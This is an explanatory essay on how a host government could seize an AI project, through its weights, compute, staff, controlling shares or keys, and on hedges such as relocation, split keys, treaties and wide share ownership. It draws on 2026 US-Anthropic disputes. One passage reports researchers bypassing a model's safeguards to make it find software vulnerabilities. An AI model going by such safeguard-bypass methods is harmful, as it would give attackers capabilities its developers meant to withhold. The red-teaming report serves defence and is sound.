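# Structural hedges against a single state seizing an AI project

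## What a host state can take from an AI project, and how

Structural hedges against seizure are arrangements that make it harder for any one government to take control of an AI project, meaning an organisation that trains and runs the most advanced AI models. The project may be a company, a consortium or a body that several governments set up by treaty. In each case, its legal seat, staff and data centres are on the territory of a host state, which has courts, police and an army. A project spread over several countries has several host states. A state seizes a project when it takes control of it against the project's own governing rules, whether by owning it, physically holding it or giving it binding orders.

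Much of what governments do to AI companies, such as taxing them, testing their models and setting safety rules, falls well short of seizure. If a state did seize a project, foreign partners who had put money, chips or people into it could suddenly be shut out. A government with sole control of far more capable AI than anyone else has could also use it against other countries or its own citizens. Proposed remedies include moving the project to another country, spreading its data centres over several countries, protecting it by treaty as states protect international organisations, splitting its decryption keys between governments, and giving outsiders an off-switch. Whether any of these helps depends on what the host state wants and how it tries to get it.

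### What there is to seize

An AI project has five things worth taking. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Compute is the chips, data centres and power supply. The staff have know-how that nobody has fully written down. The legal entity owns the weights, signs the leases and employs the people, and whoever holds enough shares or board seats decides who runs it. If the project encrypts its stored weights, the fifth thing is the set of keys that decrypts them.

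| Asset | Can someone copy it? | Can the project move it? | Can the project rebuild it after a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, quickly, and the original stays where it was | Yes, over a network or on a drive | Only by paying for the training again |
| Compute | No | Chips yes, slowly; buildings and power supply no | Yes, with years of work and a great deal of money |
| Staff and know-how | Slowly, by teaching others | If people agree to go and the state lets them out | Slowly, by hiring |
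| Legal entity and controlling shares | No | Yes, by changing its legal seat, if the state allows it | Founders can start a new company, but the old one keeps its property and contracts |
| Keys | Yes, instantly | Yes | New keys are easy to make, but useless against someone who has already decrypted a copy |

Model weights are difficult to protect because they are easy to copy. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A state can take a copy while the project keeps the original, so there are two separate harms to guard against. The project may lose its model, and the state may gain it. A backup in another country lets the project recover its model but doesn't keep the state from having it. A court can do little afterwards, since nobody can verify that a government has deleted its last copy.

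A copy of the weights is still worth much less than a working project. Some of the best evidence comes from a lawsuit between the US government and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relied on unrebutted evidence that a Claude model on a military system does not change after delivery. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. A state that took only the weights would have a very good model that stayed the same while others trained better ones. It would need the compute to train the next model and, for now, the people too.

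The same evidence suggests that a developer keeps little control over a model after handing it over. Once the military has a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. Anthropic's limits on military use are contract terms that it has no technical means of enforcing.

A data centre can't be secretly moved across a border, and the state where it stands can hold it by posting guards. But it is also easy to disable before they arrive. Staff can resign, or stay and work badly.

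### Four ways of taking control

A state can take ownership of the company by confiscating it or forcing a sale, and then appoint new managers. It acquires everything the legal entity owns at once, including, at least on paper, any assets abroad.

A host state can take physical possession of a project's data centres or model weights without changing who owns them. Police can take over a data centre, or technicians can copy the weights and leave. Both can be fast, and the copying can be secret, but police powers stop at the border.

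A host state can leave a company's owners and managers in place and order them to act. In the United States, the main instrument for this is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private firms to serve the needs of national defence. An order can reach files on servers in another country, where the host state's police can't seize them, because managers who live in the host state can obey by sending the files home.

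A ban on dealing with foreigners is also an order, one that forbids the project to serve, employ or share technology with people who are not the state's citizens. It needs separate treatment because most of the hedges depend on foreigners. Such a ban cuts the project off from the partner government, the data centre abroad and the key-holder in another capital.

Ownership gets the most attention of the four, in discussions of nationalising AI. Events in the United States in 2026 suggest that a government can take a great deal from an AI project without owning it.

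### Three American cases from 2026

The longest of the three began as a contract dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to lift every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide its models without restrictions.

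The two threats contradict each other, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out, but either would have served as pressure. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, the power closest to outright compulsion, so it remains untested against an AI company that resists.

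Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures within weeks and on 27 August issued a final ruling that they were unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, given it no hearing, and gone beyond what the statute permits. She left the government free to end its own contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

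The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. heard the challenge under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation, citing the risk of judges managing military procurement during an active conflict. It upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law as aimed at saboteurs and hostile states, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court had not yet answered. Morse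 expected it to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Only one of the two designations remains in force. The government spent the year moving its work to other suppliers rather than seizing Anthropic, and by September the Pentagon's chief technology officer put the share of classified AI work that had left the company at about 90%. The measures still put real pressure on Anthropic. By its uncontested estimate, reinstating them would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June also barred suppliers from acting without government approval to disable, degrade or modify a model that the armed forces depend on. Anthropic did not in fact have that ability, but the ban affects any hedge that relies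 on an off-switch.

The case also shows that departments of a host state can disagree, so a promise from one may not bind another. On 2 September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Axios that the administration trusted Anthropic. A day later the Pentagon official Emil Michael announced that the company was still a supply chain risk (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

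On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on defence against cyberattacks. Three days later, Lutnick's department sent the company an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

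Export controls normally govern what leaves a country, but this one also applied to some people inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its older models remained available. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

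The ban lasted eighteen days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested other models and found that much weaker ones could do the same, but still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

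Alongside the announcement, Anthropic committed to give the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, share information about newly found weaknesses quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and work towards a common security standard. Some of this continued older cooperation, and Anthropic did not present it as something given in exchange for getting its models back, so it is hard to say how much of it resulted from the ban. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, and complained about the lack of one.

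This is probably the most instructive of the three cases for the study of hedges. A product with hundreds of millions of users went offline within hours, although the government took no shares, entered no building and copied no weights. Developers in India lost access to the models overnight, without any court ruling.

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own restricted-access programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak respectively. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays the report that both lists now require government approval under a scheme called Gold Eagle, and that the White House calls participation voluntary.

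Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but part of the story is on the record. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 returned to some American organisations after "the US government's approval", and that it was coordinating with the government on access for the rest, at home and abroad. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Washington had asked OpenAI to confine its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Companies are also less free to refuse a "voluntary" arrangement a few weeks after the government has shown that it can shut down a product in an evening. If the report is right, the state decides who may use a model that it neither owns nor holds, and there is no formal order for anyone to challenge in court.

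All three cases depend on American law and one administration's attitude, and other host states have different tools. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used purely for military or national security purposes, so a European company that refused a military customer would have only its contract to rely on. Other countries have offered to host Anthropic, but any of them would also have a host state's power over the company.

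### Seizing only the controlling shares

In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, published in November as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Porcaro (2026) argues that a government that wanted ownership might not need to pay for the whole company. The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes, and Porcaro sees no other constitutional limit on what it may take. If a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, taking all of them would cost $200 million, while taking 51% would cost $102 million and give the government the same power to hire and fire the board.

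The discount becomes much larger when voting power is separated from economic ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but controls 61% of the votes. Anthropic separates them further, through two shares that have no claim on its profits or assets. The single Class T share, which a trust will control, carries the right to appoint a majority of the board. The single Class F share, which belongs to a company of the founders, carries 50.1% of the shareholder vote. A government that took both shares would run the company, while the other shareholders would still own nearly all the economic value, which Anthropic hopes the market will put at $1.4 trillion.

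Porcaro thinks the government would have to pay something for the shares, because control has value even if the shares pay nothing. The other shareholders would sue, arguing that the government had in effect taken their property too. Their case may be weaker than it looks, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and it has warned investors that the trust may act against their interests. A president who acted without Congress would also face the objection that defeated Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. Porcaro calls the idea novel, expects judges to be sceptical, and does not expect anyone to try it soon.

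The compensation a court would award is speculative, but the structural problem exists whatever the amount. Founders set up special shares so that investors cannot force them to change direction, and this concentrates control in one or two items that a government can name in a single order. OpenAI has a similar problem, since a nonprofit with 26% of its stock appoints the whole board. Taking the shares does not give a government the engineers, and Porcaro lists their departure among the likely complications.

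### A proposal with several hedges in it

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, is more specific about such dangers than most writing on international AI projects, and it ends with a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill wants a group of mostly democratic countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, so that no single country ends up in control of what comes after. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts can. The note is a work in progress that he does not plan to take further, and he calls its specifics "almost certainly off-base", but it is specific enough to be a useful running example.

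The model is Intelsat, the international organisation that launched and ran communications satellites from the 1960s. Nine states would found the new body:

- the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another;
- the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that refrain from training their own frontier models, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, except for companies, which would have no vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or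 setting its values and constraints, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. (The draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote.) The body would hire one or more existing companies to develop the models, and members would agree not to run training above a set size without its approval.

Three of the provisions are meant to stop the United States from taking the result for itself. Half of the compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to off-switches for the data centres. And the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founder, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders, six of the nine, agreed. MacAskill includes this last provision only "if technically feasible". He thinks that cost-sharing and a secure supply of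 chips could persuade the United States to accept all this.

In his scenario, the United States takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists. The timing matters because a state that seizes a project before then still needs its staff to cooperate. AI that meets his definition of AGI could do the engineers' work, so the weights and chips might then be enough.

### What to ask of each hedge

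An assessment of any hedge, including MacAskill's, should first establish which asset it protects, and then which kind of control it works against. Data centres abroad keep chips away from the host state, but they do little to deny it the weights if a full copy is also stored at home. A treaty that keeps police out of a building may not stop an order to the managers, and a hedge that relies on foreign engineers has to work even under a ban like the one of 12 June.

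How long a hedge must delay a seizure depends on what the state is taking. Weights lose their advantage when somebody trains a better model, but a data centre can take years to replace, so a few months of delay may be enough to protect weights and too short to help with a data centre. In June 2026, an arrangement that kept Fable 5 running outside the United States for three weeks would have outlasted the ban.

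The remaining question is how much a state loses by breaking the hedge. A lawsuit does a government little harm if the designation it challenges is still in force nine months later, as in the Anthropic litigation. Losing half of its compute, or being left with weights it cannot decrypt, would hurt the government far more, provided that this happens before it has got what it wanted from the project.

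## Moving the project to another country

The most direct way to keep an AI project out of one government's hands is to put it in another country, but a project is rarely all in one place. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, a London company, $45 billion over six years for computing capacity. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the capacity is on a campus in West Virginia and that Nscale was weeks away from listing its shares in New York. American police could still get to the chips, even though the supplier is British.

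### Four decisions about location

Asking where an AI project "sits" can mean four different things, and each location gives some state a different kind of power.

The state where a company is incorporated writes the law on who owns its shares and who may appoint its directors, so it can replace the owners or managers more easily than any other state. Anthropic is a Delaware company with its head office in San Francisco, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The two shares that control the company therefore exist under American law.

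Staff are subject to the state where they live and, to some extent, to their state of citizenship. A state can use this power to prosecute staff, cancel their visas, stop them from leaving, or reach the company's assets abroad by giving orders to those who are managers.

With chips, power belongs to the state that controls the ground under them, which can seize the machines or cut off their electricity.

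A state can have power over the project through its suppliers and investors, even if the project has no office there. A government can forbid a chip designer to sell to the project, a cloud company to rent to it or a bank to lend to it. This dependence is also the hardest to change. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them with Dutch machines it can't do without. A project that moved from California to Lisbon would still depend on all three countries.

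A partial move can therefore put a project under a second government without freeing it from the first. If Anthropic reincorporated in Switzerland while keeping its engineers in California and its chips in West Virginia, Swiss courts would gain power over its board, but the American government could still do nearly everything it did to the company in 2026.

### What Britain and Germany offered Anthropic

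Anthropic received several invitations that spring because of its dispute with the Pentagon. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in early March. City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* quotes his promise of a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment" and his request for a meeting about expanding in the city. As City AM describes it, the letter offered no money, chips or legal protection.

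The German approach came from a politician, not the government. Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesman for the Social Democrats, the junior partner in the governing coalition, wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. DW's *AI* (2026) sets out what he wanted them to offer:

- a base in a major city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich;
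- a group of European investors, including pension funds;
- a guarantee from the Commission and leading European countries that they would work with Anthropic in future.

Mieves admitted that the plan would probably fail and said he had meant it to sound radical. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, liked the idea but thought it unrealistic because Anthropic's main investors include Amazon and Google and the company runs on American cloud services. He preferred a joint laboratory in Europe.

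The British government's plans were more modest. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, citing the Financial Times, says science ministry officials had sketched proposals ranging from a bigger London office to a dual listing, with Anthropic selling shares on both the London and American exchanges. The prime minister's office supported the work. One person who knew the proposals called a dual listing "the dream", and PYMNTS, also citing the Financial Times, reported that it was thought unlikely.

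In April, Anthropic announced that it was expanding its London office space to hold 800 people, up from a little over 200. Rowan Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House told Shehadi, in *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*, that the dispute with the Pentagon might have sped up the decision and that the company might be sending Washington a signal. But she thought the expansion would probably have happened within a few years anyway, because of Britain's tax rates and supply of researchers. Other American developers were also expanding in London without any such dispute. In June, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) described record office deals by both OpenAI and Anthropic.

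The dual listing did not happen. Anthropic chose Nasdaq in New York. It hired an investment platform to reach investors in Britain, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*. In October it opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with the government there on AI safety and model evaluation. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* that the announcement gave no investment figure or headcount.

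The outcome was more office space abroad, while the legal seat, head office and stock listing all remained in the United States. Similarly, according to Shehadi, OpenAI withdrew in April from a major data centre project in north-east England because of energy costs and worries about copyright law, but said days later that it would more than double its British workforce.

### Leicht's argument that a frontier developer cannot be moved

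The policy writer Leicht had predicted roughly this in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* in March 2026, the week after Hegseth announced his measures against Anthropic. Leicht works on what "middle powers" such as Canada, Britain and the EU states can do about AI. He thought that people calling for a move had mistaken Anthropic for an ordinary software company, which can go wherever its engineers are happy to live. He sees a frontier developer as an enormous amount of compute with a fairly thin layer of people and software around it.

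Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at a single 2.2-gigawatt project, plus more capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data centre deal. The public AI supercomputers in the European Union's joint programme, EuroHPC, had roughly 57,000 AI chips in total. Comparing different kinds of chips by number is crude, but the average European chip would have to be about seventeen times as powerful as a Trainium2 for the totals to match. The comparison also leaves out Europe's commercial data centres, many of which belong to the same American cloud companies. Europe also could not catch up quickly. The largest planned project, a one-gigawatt supercomputer in France, had only a memorandum of understanding, and the EU's "AI gigafactories" would not operate before 2028.

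Money was also an obstacle to moving, because Anthropic hoped to be the first large AI developer to go public. If it moved, it would have to persuade its bankers and investors again, and might end up with a weak London listing in late 2027, after OpenAI had taken the early demand.

Leicht also expected the US government to retaliate. It could use export controls to stop a newly foreign Anthropic from buying American chips or renting American data centres remotely. The Pentagon had already punished the company over a contract dispute, so he saw no reason to expect restraint if Anthropic tried to leave. He thought even public invitations to move would hurt the company. They would give it no bargaining power, because Washington knew it could not go, and it would have to refuse them publicly to avoid looking disloyal.

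The figures have since grown, mostly in ways that support him. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October the company had committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The main suppliers are all American: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and, as of this year, SpaceX, with up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029.

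Anthropic owns very little of its data-centre infrastructure. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) compares the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the $321.4 billion of leases that it had signed but that had not yet started. Even in Anthropic Direct, a newer programme meant to make the company less dependent on cloud companies, partners will find the land and power and run the buildings. Renting still limits Anthropic's ability to leave, because it could move only to data centres that someone had already built, and it would still owe rent on the old ones.

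Leicht's point about money looks somewhat weaker than it did in March. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so it could pay for an expensive move. But $131 billion is less than a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend on compute, and it was planning to raise more in New York. The November prospectus offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total.

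So Leicht's argument holds for a company like Anthropic in 2026. But it depends mainly on timing and would not apply to a project that chose its location before signing any leases, as a new intergovernmental body could. Such a project would have to wait for someone to build its data centres and would remain exposed to American export controls on chips.

He himself recommends that American developers expand abroad until a sizeable minority of their compute, business and government work is in allied democracies. The allies could attract this expansion with long government contracts, investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds, quick permits for power plants, lower taxes, and copyright rules at least as permissive as America's. He considers the copyright rules important because developers would otherwise train their models only in the United States, leaving little of importance at the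 foreign sites. He would start with Canada and Europe, preferably with Britain in a leading role, and would present the plan to Washington as buying American.

Leicht mainly wants to help the allies. He argues that a country hosting part of a developer's compute can threaten to switch it off, which makes it harder for the developer to cut off that country's access to its models. He compares hosts that together hold 10% of the world's capacity for running models to oil exporters, which have often gained bargaining power from small market shares. A developer might reasonably object that this would give a second government the power it feared in the first. Leicht answers that any host can switch off a data centre, and that it is worse to have all of them under the government that has just threatened the developer. His answer supports dividing the facilities, which the next section covers, rather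 than moving them.

### Three organisations that did move

Swift, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, used to keep a copy of every message at each of its two centres, in the Netherlands and Virginia. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began to subpoena the Virginia copies, and newspapers revealed this in 2006. Swift then rebuilt its network and added a centre in Switzerland. From the beginning of 2010, messages between European banks stayed on European servers.

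This gave Europe a say over American access to the messages. The Treasury could no longer get them by serving a subpoena in Virginia, so it needed an agreement with the European Union. The European Parliament voted down the first version in February 2010. A second took effect that August. It lets the United States keep getting data, but the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each American request before Swift hands anything over.

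Moving the servers did not reduce Swift's dependence on American goodwill, because its members still needed dollars. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran against the EU's wishes, and the US Treasury warned that Swift could be penalised if it kept serving blacklisted Iranian banks. Swift suspended some of them that November, even though it was a European company that kept its European data in Europe.

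RISC-V is a free standard for the basic instructions that a processor understands, and chip designers in the United States, Europe and China all use it. The foundation in charge of it was based in Delaware, and some members worried that an American trade restriction might shut them out. In 2019 the foundation announced that it would move to Switzerland, and it finished registering there in 2020. Its move was easier because the standard was already public and it had no factories or large computers to bring. The move reassured foreign members, but American members were still subject to American law. In 2023 members of Congress from both parties asked the administration to restrict American work on RISC-V that could help China.

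The project that most resembled an AI company in its need for partners failed. In 2019 Facebook announced a digital currency called Libra, with an association in Geneva to run it. American senators warned Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe that they could expect closer scrutiny of their whole business if they took part. All three left within days, before the association had formally come into being. Those who stayed applied for a Swiss licence and renamed the project Diem. In May 2021 they withdrew the application and moved the main operations to the United States to work with a Californian bank. American regulators remained unwilling to approve it, and in January 2022 the association sold its assets to the same bank. (Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, had earlier run the Treasury department responsible for the Swift subpoenas.)

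Organisations seem to have gained more from moving when they needed less from the country they left. RISC-V needed very little. Moving could protect Swift's stored data, but not its members' access to dollars. Libra could hardly operate without American partners, and an AI project that needs American chips and cloud companies most resembles it.

### American law outside America

The United States can give orders that reach abroad more effectively than most states can, since so many technology companies are American.

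In 2013, for example, American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Microsoft fought it and won on appeal. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever the servers are. An AI project that stored its weights on servers rented from Amazon in Frankfurt would be using such a provider.

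Under the Act, officials still need a warrant or another legal order to obtain data from foreign servers, normally as part of a criminal investigation, and the provider can challenge it. The Act also doesn't require a provider to be able to decrypt its customers' files. If the project encrypts its weights and doesn't give Amazon the keys, Amazon can surrender only the encrypted version. That protection is lost if the people with the keys live in the United States, because a court can give them orders too.

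An American export rule, the foreign direct product rule, requires a licence for some goods made outside the United States if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rule to cover chips for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC, in Taiwan, stopped taking Huawei's orders because it could not make advanced chips without American tools. Since 2022 a version of the rule has covered advanced AI chips. A new AI project in Europe could therefore need the American government's permission to buy chips made in Taiwan.

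The United States can treat weights in the same way. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule also covered some models trained abroad on controlled chips. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. But the June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models showed that the government could impose a similar control overnight, by letter, without a general rule. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

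Export controls could stop a developer already in the United States from moving its project abroad. Sending the weights to another country is an export, and American law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign engineer in San Francisco as an export. A government that learned of the plan could forbid both before the project had moved anything of value.

American citizens also remain subject to some of these rules wherever they live. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted American help for advanced chip-making in China, and Chinese firms quickly lost American engineers who did not want to break the law. A project that moved abroad with a largely American staff could lose those employees if a similar order were issued.

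### What an investment treaty adds

A company can also put a foreign parent above its American business, or sell a large stake to foreigners. The US government could still seize the assets, but an investment treaty may then protect the foreign owners. In these treaties, each state promises not to expropriate investors from the other without compensation. Many let an investor take the state to international arbitration instead of relying on its courts.

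The largest arbitration award so far went to the majority shareholders of Yukos, once Russia's biggest oil company. From 2003 the Russian state made enormous tax claims against Yukos, auctioned its main production business in 2004, and had it liquidated in 2007. Most of its oil business ended up with Rosneft, a state company. The majority shareholders were holding companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, and they brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. Russia objected that Russians controlled these companies. The arbitrators decided that the companies qualified as foreign investors because they were incorporated abroad, and in 2014 awarded them about $50 billion.

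The award gave the shareholders a right to money but did not return any oil fields. Russia challenged it in the Dutch courts because the arbitration had its seat in The Hague. A court there annulled the award in 2016, an appeal court restored it in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025. By then interest had brought the debt to more than $65 billion, and the shareholders were still looking for Russian property abroad that courts would let them take. This was more than twenty years after the auction, and an AI model may be out of date within a year.

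Shareholders in an American AI company would have less to rely on. The United States is not a party to the Energy Charter Treaty, and it has no treaty with Britain or Germany that gives investors a general right to arbitration. It does have such agreements with Singapore and South Korea. But American treaties typically let the government deny protection to an American-owned holding company that does no substantial business in the treaty country, so a shell company like those in the Yukos case might get nothing. Even if a tribunal orders the return of property, the government may usually pay damages instead. Under the agreement with South Korea, arbitrators must also accept a state's invocation of its essential security interests, which a government seizing an AI project would almost certainly invoke.

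A treaty claim might still make a government hesitate. If foreigners with treaty rights owned a fifth of a company worth $1.4 trillion, they could claim up to $280 billion. But a government that wants sole control of the most capable AI in the world may think that a reasonable price, especially if it can dispute the claim for years.

### Would worldwide shareholders prevent a seizure?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more hopeful about foreign ownership. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under their host government's rules, with shares open to buyers worldwide, including foreign governments. He presents this as an alternative to a state-run project or a new international body, and his definition of the model includes reducing the risk of expropriation.

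Bostrom's main argument is political. If influential people in many countries own shares, they have a personal interest in opposing a seizure. He compares this to multinationals that build expensive infrastructure in countries with weak courts and invite prominent local families to invest alongside them. He would also have the host government publicly promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell, place some of the intellectual property in foreign holding companies, and put data centres in several countries. He also notes that investors know company law and property rights better than they would know any structure designed specially for AGI.

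The comparison with local families works best for shareholders inside the host state, who vote, fund campaigns and know ministers. A pension fund in Norway can put little pressure on a president except by selling its shares. So the most promising part of the proposal may be millions of ordinary American shareholders, whose savings would fall in value if the government damaged the company. This is untested, because Anthropic was still privately held when the government acted against it in 2026.

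Large investors proved less dependable, since owning shares in a project does not guarantee that an investor will take its side. Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Yet the finding behind the June order came from Amazon's own researchers, and media reports say the company took it to the White House. Amazon may simply have been alarmed, and some reports say it told Anthropic first. But it also sells rival models and has much other business that depends on the government.

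Bostrom's model also leaves the host government with most of the powers it used in 2026. The government could still block products, insist on vetting technical staff and halt the development of more advanced models until they met its standards. Bostrom wants it to have these powers for safety, and he acknowledges that investors may fear expropriation in all but name. He also thinks AGI companies may be more tempting targets than arms manufacturers, since they could make huge profits while employing few people. So wide ownership may discourage a government from confiscating the company, but it does little to stop the government from giving the company orders.

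The model might even raise the risk of seizure. Bostrom suggests letting any one country, including rivals of the United States, hold up to perhaps 20% of the shares. A president looking for a reason to intervene could cite a Chinese stake of that size, and American law already allows the government to limit foreign ownership on security grounds.

The other problem is voting power. Bostrom gives the example of ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000 votes, all with a claim on the profits. If special shares made up 1% of the total, they would carry about 91% of the votes, and a government could take a majority by seizing special shares equal to about 0.55% of the company. This is the cheap route to control that Porcaro describes, and the millions of ordinary shareholders would be no obstacle to it. Bostrom says that voting rights should ideally be spread widely too,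 and the model protects against seizure only if they are. Anthropic is selling ordinary shares to the public without spreading voting rights in this way. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalisation among the political risks for its investors.

Bostrom's claim is therefore plausible for an open confiscation of the whole company, which would hurt many voters and cost a great deal. It is much weaker for a quiet seizure of the controlling shares, and it does not hold for binding orders.

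### Ships and satellites

International law leaves little room for avoiding a host state by putting computers at sea or in orbit, as some people hope to do. On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and any country's navy may board a ship without a flag. A coastal state is sovereign within twelve nautical miles of its coast and has jurisdiction over fixed platforms used for economic purposes up to 200 nautical miles out.

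The one well-known attempt was by HavenCo, a company that began offering server space in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast that its occupants call an independent country. Britain had extended its territorial waters to include the fort in 1987. HavenCo attracted few customers, depended on the mainland for supplies, and closed in 2008 without the British government having to raid it.

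The rule in space is similar. Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers an object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in orbit. Only a launching state may register an object, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. The treaty also makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it. An orbital data centre that an American company launches from Florida and registers in the United States is as much under American jurisdiction as one in Virginia.

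Putting the chips in orbit makes physical seizure difficult. Police can't post guards on a satellite, and the chips would be hard to bring back to Earth for another use. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, into orbit, so the idea is past the planning stage. But a state that wants control can target the satellites' operators or the ground stations they use to send commands. It can also refuse to license the next launch, and a project needs many launches because chips wear out or become outdated within a few years and the replacements are made on Earth.

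### Choosing a new host

Some state will have power over an AI project wherever it moves, but moving can still be worthwhile if the new host is less likely to abuse that power. A small country with independent courts and no ambition to dominate others may have little reason to seize a project. However, it may also be unable to protect the project from a larger country that wants to seize it.

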